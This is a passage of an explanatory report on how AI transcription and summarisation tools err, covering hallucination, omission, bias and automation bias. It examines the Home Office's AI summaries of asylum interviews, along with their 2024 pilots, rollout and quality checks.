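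The levels also suit automated decisions better than summaries. In the 2023 table, the main protection at Levels III and IV is that a human must make the final decision. An office that uses summaries already meets this condition, and the table does not require the official to open the source material. The duty to test before launch is more useful for summaries, since a tool that regularly omits explanations like the one on page 20 can make outcomes unfair. The Directive does not specify how many such omissions are too many.

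## What transcripts and summaries get wrong

A department has to define what counts as an omission before it can set a limit on them. It also has to look for other kinds of error, because a check that catches one kind can easily miss another.

### Six kinds of error

The table uses fictional passages from the asylum interview to illustrate six kinds of error.

| Error | In the interview | In the summary |
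|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Two men attacked her. | "Two men attacked her with a knife." |
| Omission | She gives two years for the attack and explains that one follows the Ethiopian calendar. | The two years, without the explanation. |
| Wrong attribution | Her brother belonged to an opposition party. | "She belonged to an opposition party." |
| Lost uncertainty | "I think he was a policeman, but it was dark." | "A policeman attacked her." |
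| Changed emphasis | She talks about the attack for 40 minutes and mentions once that she hopes to work in Britain. | Opens with her hope of working in Britain and gives the attack one line. |
| Lost subtext | She is silent for almost a minute before she names the attacker. | "She named the attacker." |

The categories overlap, since a summary that drops "I think" has also omitted something, but they need different checks. An official can catch the invented knife by searching the transcript for the word. A similar search would seem to confirm the false claim about the party, because the transcript does mention the party. A summary with the wrong emphasis may contain no false sentences. The official would need the recording to find the silence.

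Omissions are harder to notice than inventions because there is nothing on the page to check. A 500-word summary has perhaps 25 sentences, and the official can look up each one in the transcript. To find an omission, she has to read the whole 15,000-word interview, checking whether each fact is in the summary and, if not, whether it matters. By then she hardly needs the summary. Page references, like those in the DBS summaries, help her find only the inventions.

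### Faithfulness and coverage

Researchers distinguish faithfulness, the share of a summary's statements that the source supports, from coverage, the share of the material facts that the summary includes. Suppose an experienced official identifies 20 material facts in the interview. The summary correctly includes 17 of them and adds one false statement, the one about the knife.

- Coverage is 17 ÷ 20, or 85%.
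- Faithfulness is 17 ÷ 18, or about 94%.

The F1 score, a common way to combine the two, is 2 × 17 ÷ (20 + 18), or about 89%. A supplier that advertises only the faithfulness score can claim 94% for a summary with three facts missing. A one-sentence summary would score 100% on faithfulness if the sentence were true. The Home Office's figure of 9% of summaries being inaccurate may also ignore omissions.

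None of these scores depends on which facts are missing. If the summary leaves out the applicant's route to the airport, her brother's job and the date on her passport, the official may well reach the same decision as she would from the full interview. If one of the three missing facts is instead the explanation on page 42, the official may refuse the claim, but coverage is still 85%. Averaging over many cases doesn't help, because a tool that kept 19 of the 20 facts in every file and always dropped the explanation of an apparent contradiction would average 95%.

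A better test would first mark the facts that could decide each case, then report how many summaries kept all of them. Small error rates add up within a file. If a tool handles each fact correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets every fact right in only about 82% of files with 20 facts.

Transcripts have a similar problem. The standard measure, word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. If a tool drops "not" from "I did not see his face" in a 15,000-word interview, the mistake reverses the meaning of the sentence but adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the error rate.

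Listing the material facts by hand is slow, and two officials may produce different lists, so developers often use software to check summaries. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) compared such checkers with human judgements on eight collections of summaries. The best checker used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from that year, and its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful summaries, averaged 64%. Guessing would score 50%. Checkers built on newer models may do better, but even a perfect test of faithfulness would pass a faithful summary that omits a material fact.

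### When the recording is silent

Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, can write a fluent sentence when nobody is speaking. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that the same phrases came up often enough to compile a list of them for deletion. Whisper also sometimes repeats the same text over and over.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for invented text in Whisper's transcripts of nearly 40 hours of interviews with 437 people in the United States. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper once in April 2023 and again in May. Because inventions often changed between runs, they picked out segments where the two transcripts differed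 and had more words than the human transcript, then checked these by hand.

Researchers confirmed that the speech-to-text tool Whisper had invented text in 187 of the audio segments they tested, or 1.4%. In one, a speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added a passage about a "terror knife" and several killings. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, a made-up relationship or illness, or a link to a website.

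The segments averaged only ten seconds, so the 187 with invented text amount to about five per hour of recording. The true number was probably higher, since the method missed any invented text that was the same in both runs.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from other speakers. Pauses probably explain part of the difference. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained little or no detectable speech, compared with 15% for other speakers. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that very elderly people and non-native speakers could face the same problem, though their results do not establish this. If an asylum applicant falls silent for almost a minute, the software could invent text during the silence.

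The 1.4% figure is out of date. OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023, and when the researchers retested the 187 segments that December, Whisper still invented text in only 12. That retest could not reveal new inventions in other segments, so they also reran a random 250 from the full set and found invented text in one.

But newer versions of Whisper still produce text from silence and noise. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues gave the large-v3 version recordings without speech, and it produced text for 87% of them. Their correction reduced this to 27% and made transcripts of real speech only slightly worse. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test of the same version that found a rate of 40%, so the rate probably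 depends heavily on the recordings. None of these figures measures the error rate for interviews, which consist mostly of speech.

Whisper no longer seems to be the only speech recogniser that invents text. Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments on which Whisper had failed through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. But using only Whisper's failures favoured the other services. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer recognisers from other developers wrote text for between 25% and 29% of files that contained only noise. Developers also train some other recognisers on Whisper's transcripts (*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, 2026), so its faults can spread to them.

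Mishearing is a more ordinary error. Parker considers newer speech recognition far more accurate than the old, but its accuracy is uneven. According to *A comparative assessment of AI and manual transcription quality in health data*, many tools do well in English but vary significantly on non-English words and speech that mixes languages. Earlier research cited in *Careless Whisper* found that speech recognition did worse for speakers of African American English. A reader who sees "orchestra violence" can usually work out that the speaker said "orchestra violins". But she has no such clue if the software replaces the name of the applicant's village with that of another real village.

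In social care, such errors have reached official files. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to the advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026). CARE reports that some records contained false warnings of suicidal ideation. A social worker who believed one might well act urgently on something the person never said.

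Interviews cannot show how common these errors are, and the councils probably don't know either. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* quotes the institute as calling current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch". The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports that the social workers disagreed considerably about how reliable the tools were. BASW's *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that some also worried the record would lose their own voice and professional judgement. This is a form of lost subtext, since what a social worker noticed about a family may never have been said aloud.

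### Long files and repeated summaries

A summary of a correct transcript can still be poor if the model relies on some parts of the transcript more than others. Wan and colleagues tested this on six collections of texts, including news stories and scientific papers. Most inputs had five documents or sections, and the researchers scored how faithful the summaries were to each document or section.

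The researchers first had to separate faithfulness from coverage. Suppose a summary has five sentences, each an accurate account of a different document. If the summary is checked against any one document, only one sentence has support, so the summary appears to be 20% faithful. They therefore compared each sentence with the document that best supported it.

In four of the six collections, summaries were generally less faithful to the middle documents than to the first or last. The researchers then changed the position of the most important documents. In one collection, GPT-4o's faithfulness score was 62% with the most important document in the middle and about 68% with it at either end. In the two collections of scientific papers, however, scores were highest with the most important documents in the middle. In the collection with the longest inputs, about 88,000 words, the score was 85%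 with the important documents at the end and 63% with them at the beginning.

These results come from models from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages do not describe current tools. A department could test its own tool for the same problem by moving the applicant's explanation from page 42 to page 5 or page 25 of a test transcript, running the tool several times on each version, and counting how often the explanation appears in the summary.

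Changing the prompt may not solve the problem. GPT-4o often failed to focus on the middle documents when the researchers told it to. For one set of medical papers, telling it to focus on the top documents produced the most faithful account of the middle ones. The prompt may also have no heading that fits the explanation, wherever it comes in the interview.

Errors can compound when a tool summarises a transcript and then summarises the summary. Suppose the transcript preserves 98% of the material facts, and each of two summaries keeps 85% of what it receives. The final text then has about 71% of the original facts (0.98 × 0.85 × 0.85). The real loss may be smaller, because a fact prominent enough to survive the first summary is more likely to survive the second. False statements can also survive. If the first summary wrongly mentions a knife, the second can repeat the error while accurately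 summarising the first.

Wan and colleagues tested two methods of this kind on GPT-4o. One summarised each document separately and merged the results, while the other updated a single summary as each new document arrived. In every collection the researchers tested, both methods produced less faithful summaries than a single ordinary prompt did. Developers still need methods like these for files that run to thousands of pages.

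### Differences between men's and women's care records

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used real records to test whether a summary changes with the person's gender. Rickman took descriptions of 617 older people's needs from a London council and made a second version of each with only the gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

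Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, showed no significant differences between men and women, but Google's Gemma, released the same year, did. Overall, Gemma's summaries used 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health for men than for women. They used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, often to describe a medical history. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

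The woman's summary is true, and an official who read only that one would probably see nothing wrong. But councils allocate care according to need, and her needs look vaguer than the man's. Rickman did not test whether social workers would give her less care.

Omissions explained most of the differences. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had invented one, out of about 1.6 million opportunities. Counting every term in every summary as a separate opportunity makes the result look better than it is. The rate is about one invented term per 1,650 summaries, which is still low, but the search covered only diagnoses and would have missed an invented fall or a quarrel with a carer.

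The original descriptions were only 200 to 500 words long, so the study does not show how either model would treat a file covering 20 years. It also has no summaries by social workers for comparison. Its most useful finding for a council is that two models of the same age behaved differently on the same records, so testing one tool does not show how another will behave.

### Research findings and human summaries

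A summary can also make a claim sound more general or more certain than the source does. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested ten models on 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. It checked the resulting 4,900 summaries for three changes: a finding about a study's participants became a claim about people in general, the past tense became the present, or a description became a recommendation.

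For example, one abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A version of Llama summarised the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The summary left out the doses and the 26 weeks, and it added a general claim about safety.

A broad conclusion of this kind appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the researchers told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. Summaries by three versions of Anthropic's Claude did not differ significantly from the originals, so machine summaries do not inevitably have this fault. The researchers could also lower some models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Setting it to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion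 by 76%.

Some of these changes are slight. Few doctors would treat a patient differently because a summary says that surgery "is associated" with a lower risk of cancer where the abstract says it "was associated". But a similarly small edit can matter a lot in an asylum case. If a summary changes "I think he was a policeman" to "he was a policeman", and the applicant expresses doubt again at a later interview, an official may think she has changed her story.

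The newer models in the study generally overgeneralised more than the older ones. But the researchers ran their last tests in March 2025, and developers have since released successors to all ten models. The rates could now be higher or lower, so an office would need to test the model it uses, preferably with its own prompt. None of the summarisation studies here tested a 2026 model on a case file of hundreds of pages.

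Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with those that medical experts had written of the same 100 articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. For the models' summaries, the odds were 4.85 times as high as for the experts'. This is good evidence that careful specialists did better than the models of the time, but an official summarising her fourth interview of the day might not do so.

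People also leave things out. In the South Korean trial, the four social workers told Joung and colleagues that the AI note-taker brought up information they had missed during client interviews. The trial lasted two weeks and the finding rests on the social workers' impressions, so it cannot show whether the tool missed less than they did overall. To find out, researchers would have to give officials and the tool the same interviews and check both sets of notes against one list of material facts.

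## How summaries and rankings change what readers notice and decide

A list of material facts would show what the officials and the tool each missed, but not whether those omissions changed any decisions. An official might notice a gap in the summary and go back to the interview, so the omission would do no harm. Even a summary with no errors might change her decision because it puts the conflicting dates first.

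It is very hard to prove that a summary or ranking changed a particular decision. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it is often difficult, and sometimes impossible, to say what an unbiased person would have decided. Researchers therefore give one group the tool's output and another group the source material, or a different version of the output, and compare their decisions. Many of these experiments use scores, recommendations or shopping reviews instead of case files, so their results may not apply to an asylum or benefits office.

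### Anchoring on the first account

Anchoring is the influence of the first information people see on their later judgements. In the best-known demonstration, published by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, even though the number was irrelevant to the question.

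A summary is much more relevant to an asylum claim than a wheel is, so the official has good reason to let it influence her. But if she reads that the applicant "gave different years for the attack" before reading the interview, she may take the explanation on page 42 for an excuse. An official who starts with the interview reaches that explanation one page after the second date, before she has settled on a view. So reading all 50 pages may not undo the effect of reading the summary first. This is an extrapolation, since the classic experiments tested numbers, not stories. A colleague's covering note could have the same effect.

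The summary may also favour whatever the applicant said first. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had language models summarise news interviews and product reviews. They split each original into thirds and used software to score how close in meaning the summary was to each third. They counted a summary as favouring the beginning if its score for the first third was more than 0.05 higher than its score for the middle third. On average, the models favoured the beginning in about 10% of cases.

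The measure is rough. People often put their main point first, in which case a good summary should resemble the opening. The measure also ignores the last third of the text, where the asylum applicant gives her second date and explains it.

### Accepting errors and missing what the tool leaves out

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it leaves out. An official makes the first mistake if the tool invents a knife in its summary and she disbelieves the applicant because the medical report doesn't mention one. She makes the second if she doesn't look for risks because the summary lists none under "Risks on return". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says people made both mistakes with older automated systems in aviation and monitoring tasks. It also cites evidence of automation bias in decisions made with AI, including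 medical diagnosis, but says the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an ethics article, distinguishes a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, people follow a system's cue, or the absence of one, without looking at contrary evidence that is easily available. In the strong form, they know about the evidence and follow the system anyway. Suppose an AI summary omits an applicant's explanation, which appears on page 42 of the file. An official who never opens page 42 shows the weak form, which the article associates with negligence. An official who has read page 42 and still writes that the applicant offered no explanation shows the strong form.

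Silence is a bigger problem with summaries than with alarms. A pilot can draw a conclusion about one fault when a cockpit alarm stays off, but when a summary doesn't mention a subject, the subject may never have come up or the tool may have dropped it.

People do not simply accept whatever a machine produces. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. Participants told that the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those told it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. In a second experiment, which varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, the source of the prediction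 made no significant difference.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They did not find it in a third experiment, which they ran with Dutch civil servants soon after a scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on families receiving childcare benefits. The scandal may have made the civil servants more careful. If selective adherence extends to summaries, an official might check a summary that surprises her but accept one that fits what she already believes about applicants from a particular country. A department that measured only how often officials open the interview would miss this.

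The null result on automation bias shows only that people did not trust an algorithm more than an expert. They may have trusted both too much. A department deciding whether to introduce summaries needs to know how officials decide with and without them.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which members of the public followed wrong advice from a decision aid in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. Both groups more often rejected correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. That comparison depends partly on how often the aid was right, because people could reject correct advice only in trials where the aid gave it.

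Aversion to summaries also has different consequences from aversion to recommendations. Someone who rejects a correct recommendation may get the answer wrong, while an official who distrusts a summary will probably read the interview instead. That takes the department more time but may well improve the decision.

Evidence from social work is also encouraging, although it concerns scores rather than summaries. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff who screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline in the United States. The software showed them a risk score for each call, but a fault made some scores wrong. Staff changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

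They could presumably do this because they had other information about the family and could see that the score did not fit. An official who has read only the summary has nothing to check it against, so the hotline result supports human review only when the reviewer knows something the tool did not tell her.

*Computer Says No* (2021), an article on responsibility in organisations that use decision-support systems, cites research showing that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and consider more information. But it also cites a laboratory study suggesting that people can shift blame for a bad outcome more easily onto a machine than onto another person. An official who has to sign a refusal might therefore be more careful, or she might sign it believing that any mistake will be the software's fault.

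Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed the research in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and concluded that explaining how a system reached its output may make the system more acceptable to users but often does not improve their accuracy or reduce automation bias. Spending more effort on checking, however, made people less complacent about wrong recommendations. The nearest thing to an explanation in a summary is a page reference, which could easily make the summary look reliable to an official who never follows it.

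### Tone and wording

Describing the same options in different words can change which one people choose, which psychologists call a framing effect. "She could not name the attacker at first" and "She named the attacker after a pause" could both describe the silence in the interview, but the first sounds worse for the applicant.

Language models change the tone of what they summarise fairly often. Alessa and colleagues used another model to label each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the label changed in about 26% of cases. In an earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), the four models tested turned between 7% and 9% of news interviews from neutral to negative, and between 9% and 13% from negative to neutral. Complete reversals between positive and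 negative were rare, occurring in less than 1% of the news interviews and between 1.6% and 4% of the product reviews.

For asylum interviews, the shift from negative to neutral language may matter most. An applicant who describes being beaten and threatened might be summarised as having "experienced difficulties with the authorities". This is consistent with her account, but an official who reads only the summary could underestimate the danger she faces.

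However, a summary can change a review's tone without distorting it. In one example from the earlier version, a customer calls a tablet fun and useful, then complains about its storage, battery and speakers and says he is returning it. The software labelled the review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary negative. The summary left out several compliments but reported the return, which a shopper could reasonably regard as the main point.

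The same researchers then tested whether changes in tone affect people's choices. They had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or machine-written summaries of those reviews. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for people who read the originals. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%, though the university reports it as a 32% increase.

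This is the most direct experiment here on how machine summaries affect choices, and it shows that a summary can have a large effect on people who are free to disagree with it. The researchers deliberately chose examples with extreme changes of tone, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect of an ordinary summary is. They also compared summaries with full reviews, so they can't separate the effect of the wording from that of giving people less to read. Comparing two equally long summaries, one neutral and one slanted, would isolate the effect of the wording.

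Abeer Alessa, who led the study, said the impact could be much more extreme when the stakes are high. It could also be smaller, because nobody in the experiment had to spend money, whereas an official has to give reasons for a refusal, and a judge may read them.

Other research suggests that machine summaries are more slanted than human ones, at least in news. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compared summaries from 27 models with human-written ones and found that the models' summaries often showed more framing, particularly on science and public health. They did not measure how the summaries affected readers. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) found that talking to politically biased chatbots influenced people's political decisions, though slightly less for those who already knew more about AI. A chatbot can argue with people and answer their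 objections, so it may well influence them more than a written summary would.

Organisations can also choose to slant a summary. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, a study of review summaries on shopping sites, distinguishes summaries that cover strengths and weaknesses, such as Amazon's, from those that cover only strengths, such as the car dealer CarMax's. A public body makes a similar choice if its prompt asks for "concerns" but not for evidence in an applicant's favour.

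### Position in a list

A ranking tool affects decisions without writing a word. The simplest model of this treats the use of an item as two steps:

*chance that someone uses an item = chance that they look at it × chance that they judge it relevant once they have looked*

Suppose a probation officer searches a file and gets a list of contact notes. She looks at the first note 95% of the time and the tenth only 20% of the time. The two notes are equally good, and she would judge either one relevant 60% of the time if she read it.

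- Rank 1: 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, or 57%
- Rank 10: 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, or 12%

These percentages are invented, and the real ones would depend on her screen, her workload and the search. With these numbers, she is almost five times as likely to use the first note as the tenth, although the two are equally relevant. Even if she always found the tenth note relevant after reading it, she would use it only 20% of the time.

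The gap can grow if the software learns from what staff use. In 100 searches, officers would use the first note 57 times and the tenth 12 times, so a simple program would score the first as much more relevant. Developers can correct for this by dividing each count by the chance that an officer looked at the note. Both notes would then score the same, since 57 ÷ 0.95 = 60 and 12 ÷ 0.20 = 60. However, developers would need a good estimate of how often officers look at each position, and the method fails for notes that nobody sees.

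The model also leaves out any effect of position on the officer's judgement once she has opened a note. In practice she may trust the first result more because it came first. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson (2015) tested a related effect on 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read about election candidates using a search engine that the researchers controlled, and some of them saw pages favouring one candidate first. The biased order shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, and it could be disguised so that participants showed no awareness of it.

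Many of these participants knew little about the candidates, so they had few other reasons to prefer one. A probation officer who has supervised someone for a year would probably be harder to sway, while a caseworker opening a file for the first time is more like the undecided voters.

When a tool ranks people and applies a cut-off, nobody looks at those below it, however relevant their answers are. The same is true of the passages that the DBS search tool discards.

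### Reading less of the interview

Most obviously, a summary changes a decision by leading the official to read less. This does not always make her worse informed. Suppose she misses 20% of the material facts when she reads an interview quickly, and the tool's summaries omit 15% of them. If she reads the summary and then the interview as before, she misses only the facts that she overlooks and the summary omits, which is 0.20 × 0.15, or 3%. If the summary leads her to skim the interview, so that she overlooks 80% of the facts in it, she misses 0.80 × 0.15, or 12%.

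| What the official reads | Share of all material facts she notices | Her chance of noticing a fact the summary omits |
|---|---|---|
| The interview, quickly | 80% | 80% |
| The summary, then the interview as before | 97% | 80% |
| The summary, then a skim of the interview | 88% | 20% |
| The summary only | 85% | 0% |

These figures, also invented, assume that the official who skims takes in everything in the summary and that she and the tool do not tend to miss the same facts. Under these assumptions, she notices more facts overall than she did without the tool, and in much less time. This fits the impression of the South Korean social workers whose AI note-taker brought up things they had missed.

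But her chance of noticing the explanation on page 42, which the summary omits, falls from 80% to 20%. A department that measured only the average would record an improvement even though this applicant would be considerably worse off, so supporters and opponents of these tools could both be right about the same office.

The evidence on how much less officials read when they have a summary is mostly indirect. Alessa and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts who used language models accepted the models' suggestions without much revision. The ICO found that the hiring managers it studied barely looked at low-scoring candidates when there were many applications. Neither finding concerns officials with a case summary, who may have a duty to read the whole file.

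### When the summary becomes part of the file

If an official writes a refusal based on the summary, the refusal also mentions the conflicting dates and leaves out the calendar. If a colleague later reviews the decision and writes a note, three documents in the file contain the doubt, and only the interview, by far the longest document, contains the explanation.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes such systems as a loop, in which data leads to an output, the output to an action, and the action to new data. A fault at one point in the loop can spread to the others. Here the tool's omission affects the refusal, which then becomes source material for whoever handles the case next.

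If that person also uses a summarisation tool, the repetition may make the doubt look more important. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that something similar happens on Amazon, where AI summaries give too much weight to fake reviews because the software looks for common themes and fake reviews tend to resemble one another. A tool that summarised the asylum file by its recurring themes could likewise give the conflicting dates more weight, although all three mentions come from one sentence. Zhai and Ching studied only shopping reviews, so someone would have to test this on real files.

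Organisations lost facts in this way long before they had AI. The Australian minister's summary of land claims, for example, omitted a uranium deposit that his department knew about.

False statements can also spread in social care. CARE has reported false warnings of suicidal ideation in records that other professionals may rely on. Suppose the note of a home visit contains one such warning, and a school and a health visitor each copy it into their own records. A new social worker on the case will find it in three places and may reasonably think that three people were worried. If the council has deleted the recording of the visit, she can't easily find out that nobody said it.

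She is also less likely to question it than the colleague who made the visit, who might remember the conversation. *Computer Says No* suggests that direct contact with the people affected could make decision-makers examine a system's suggestions more closely. Officials who take over a case later often have less such contact, and the text may no longer show that software wrote it.

None of these experiments tracked how a summary was used in a real case, so they cannot show how often such mistakes go uncorrected. An ordinary review may miss them. A manager who checks the refusal letter against the summary will find the same two dates in both, because the official copied them from the summary.

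## The Home Office's asylum summaries: trial, rollout and checks

The Home Office relied on ordinary quality reviews when it trialled AI summaries on asylum claims in 2024. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials who had the summaries made decisions of much the same quality as officials who did not. In April 2026 the department gave the tool to all its asylum caseworkers. By the end of July its specialists had checked 203 of the new summaries and failed 45.

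That tool, ACS, gives the official a short document to remind her what the claim is about. The department's other tool, APS, is a chat interface that finds and summarises passages from the department's country policy and information notes and its answers to earlier research requests. Officials are supposed to open the full note as well.

The Home Office has said publicly only that ACS uses "a Large Language Model". Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published on 12 October 2026, identifies the model behind both tools as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the department accesses through Microsoft's Azure service. Documents that the campaign group Foxglove obtained in 2025 described a GPT-4-based model, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. Wan and colleagues found GPT-4o less faithful to some parts of a long input than to others. If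 ACS uses GPT-4o, the Home Office has a specific reason to test whether ACS drops facts from particular parts of a transcript.

The evaluation claims that the tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". This is true in the sense that ACS produces no grant or refusal. A rule forbids officials from reading the summary, skipping the transcript and writing a refusal, but the evaluation describes nothing in the software that would stop them. Reading the transcript is also part of the process, and it is where the department measured the time that ACS saves.

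### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office ran each pilot in two decision-making units, which it chose because they were available. Officials logged their own cases.

| | ACS | APS |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May to June, then September to October | October to December |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
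| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses | 26 (43%), then 6 (13%) | 39 (78%) |

The 23-minute saving was 32%, so officials must have spent about 72 minutes on a transcript without ACS and about 49 with it. For an interview of 15,000 words, that means reading about 310 words a minute instead of 210. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that officials save time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This is probably too strong, since someone who already knows the outline could read 310 words a minute, though that is brisk. But the 49-minute average could equally well include some officials who read the whole transcript and others who barely looked at it.

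The size of the saving is also uncertain. With only 15 officials in the comparison group, a few slow readers could account for much of the gap, and the evaluation gives no margin of error. For APS, the Home Office checked that both groups had a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum. It reported no such check for the ACS time saving.

Critics often cite the finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the ACS summaries. That is six of the 26 respondents to the first survey; the Home Office discarded the second because so few people replied. In the same survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using it, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. Some officials told interviewers that ACS saved them little time because it didn't show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers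 had left out page references to keep the pilot technically simple.

APS users said it gave them enough information and references for 82% of their queries, but only 54% of those surveyed said they would keep using it. Some preferred to search the country notes directly.

### The faulty summaries that officials never saw

Technical specialists checked every ACS summary before officials received it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information, and officials handled those cases in the usual way.

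This was a sensible precaution with real claims, but it limits what we can learn from the pilot. If ACS had omitted the applicant's explanation on page 42 and a specialist had noticed, the official would have decided the claim from the transcript without seeing the faulty summary. The summary would have reached the official only if nobody noticed the omission. The pilot's finding on quality therefore applies to ACS combined with a specialist who checked every page of its output. It does not show what happens when the 9% reach officials too.

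Even for the screened summaries, the finding is weak. Reviewers looked at a dip sample of decisions from each group and recorded the results in Calibre, the department's quality assurance system. The proportion of decisions they sustained was similar in both groups. The evaluation omits the size of the sample, but the number of logged cases sets an upper limit on how much it could have shown. Suppose the reviewers had checked a decision in every one of the 334 and 95 cases, and about 60% passed. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be:

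*1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 334 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 95) ≈ 0.11*

So ACS could have lowered the share of sound decisions by several percentage points without the reviewers being able to distinguish the drop from chance. A dip sample is smaller, so it would miss even larger effects.

The Home Office adds that none of the reasons for faulting a decision related to the tool. But a reviewer who saw that an official had ignored the explanation would presumably record that the official failed to consider the evidence. Unless the reviewer also compared the summary with the transcript, they would not know that ACS had left the explanation out.

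The department explored over-reliance through 11 interviews with officials after the second phase. None of them thought the summary had influenced their decisions or could have done, since it didn't replace any stage of the process. People are poor judges of what influences them. In Epstein and Robertson's search experiment, undecided voters shifted their preferences without any apparent awareness of the bias in the results. The officials may have been right about themselves, but their answers are weak evidence either way. Their reason also doesn't rule out influence, because a briefing can influence a decision without replacing any stage of it. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, told Parliament in April 2026 that AI provides information that can "further inform choices" (*Asylum*, 2026).

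The Home Office could use claims it has already decided to test the missing case, in which a summary omits a material fact, without putting anyone at risk. It could give some officials such a summary and others the transcript alone, then compare their decisions.

### Rollout and ministers' answers

The evaluation recommended that the department fix the tools' known limitations before a full rollout, monitor them continuously in the early stages, and evaluate them again on a larger scale after deployment. The department rolled out APS to all asylum decision-makers in July 2025, three months after the evaluation came out. In December, Norris told Parliament that ACS would follow in the new year and that the department was also working on an assistant for writing asylum letters (*Asylum*, 2025). If that assistant drafts refusals, the Home Office will be using AI for more than summarising.

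ACS went live on 27 April 2026. In an answer dated the next day, Norris said the approach to evaluating it and collecting feedback "is being set out". Caseworkers were therefore using the summaries before the department had settled how to monitor them. A week earlier, when an MP asked about error rates, Norris had referred to the pilots, in which specialists screened every summary.

His main assurance was that officials must read all the evidence before they decide, and that regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document. Those checks examine the official's work. According to Illingworth, Norris confirmed in a June letter, and his successor, Anna Turley, in an August letter, that the mandatory monthly check does not cover the summary.

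Officials can also report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth thinks this low number reflects underreporting more than the quality of the summaries, and the specialists' checks support him.

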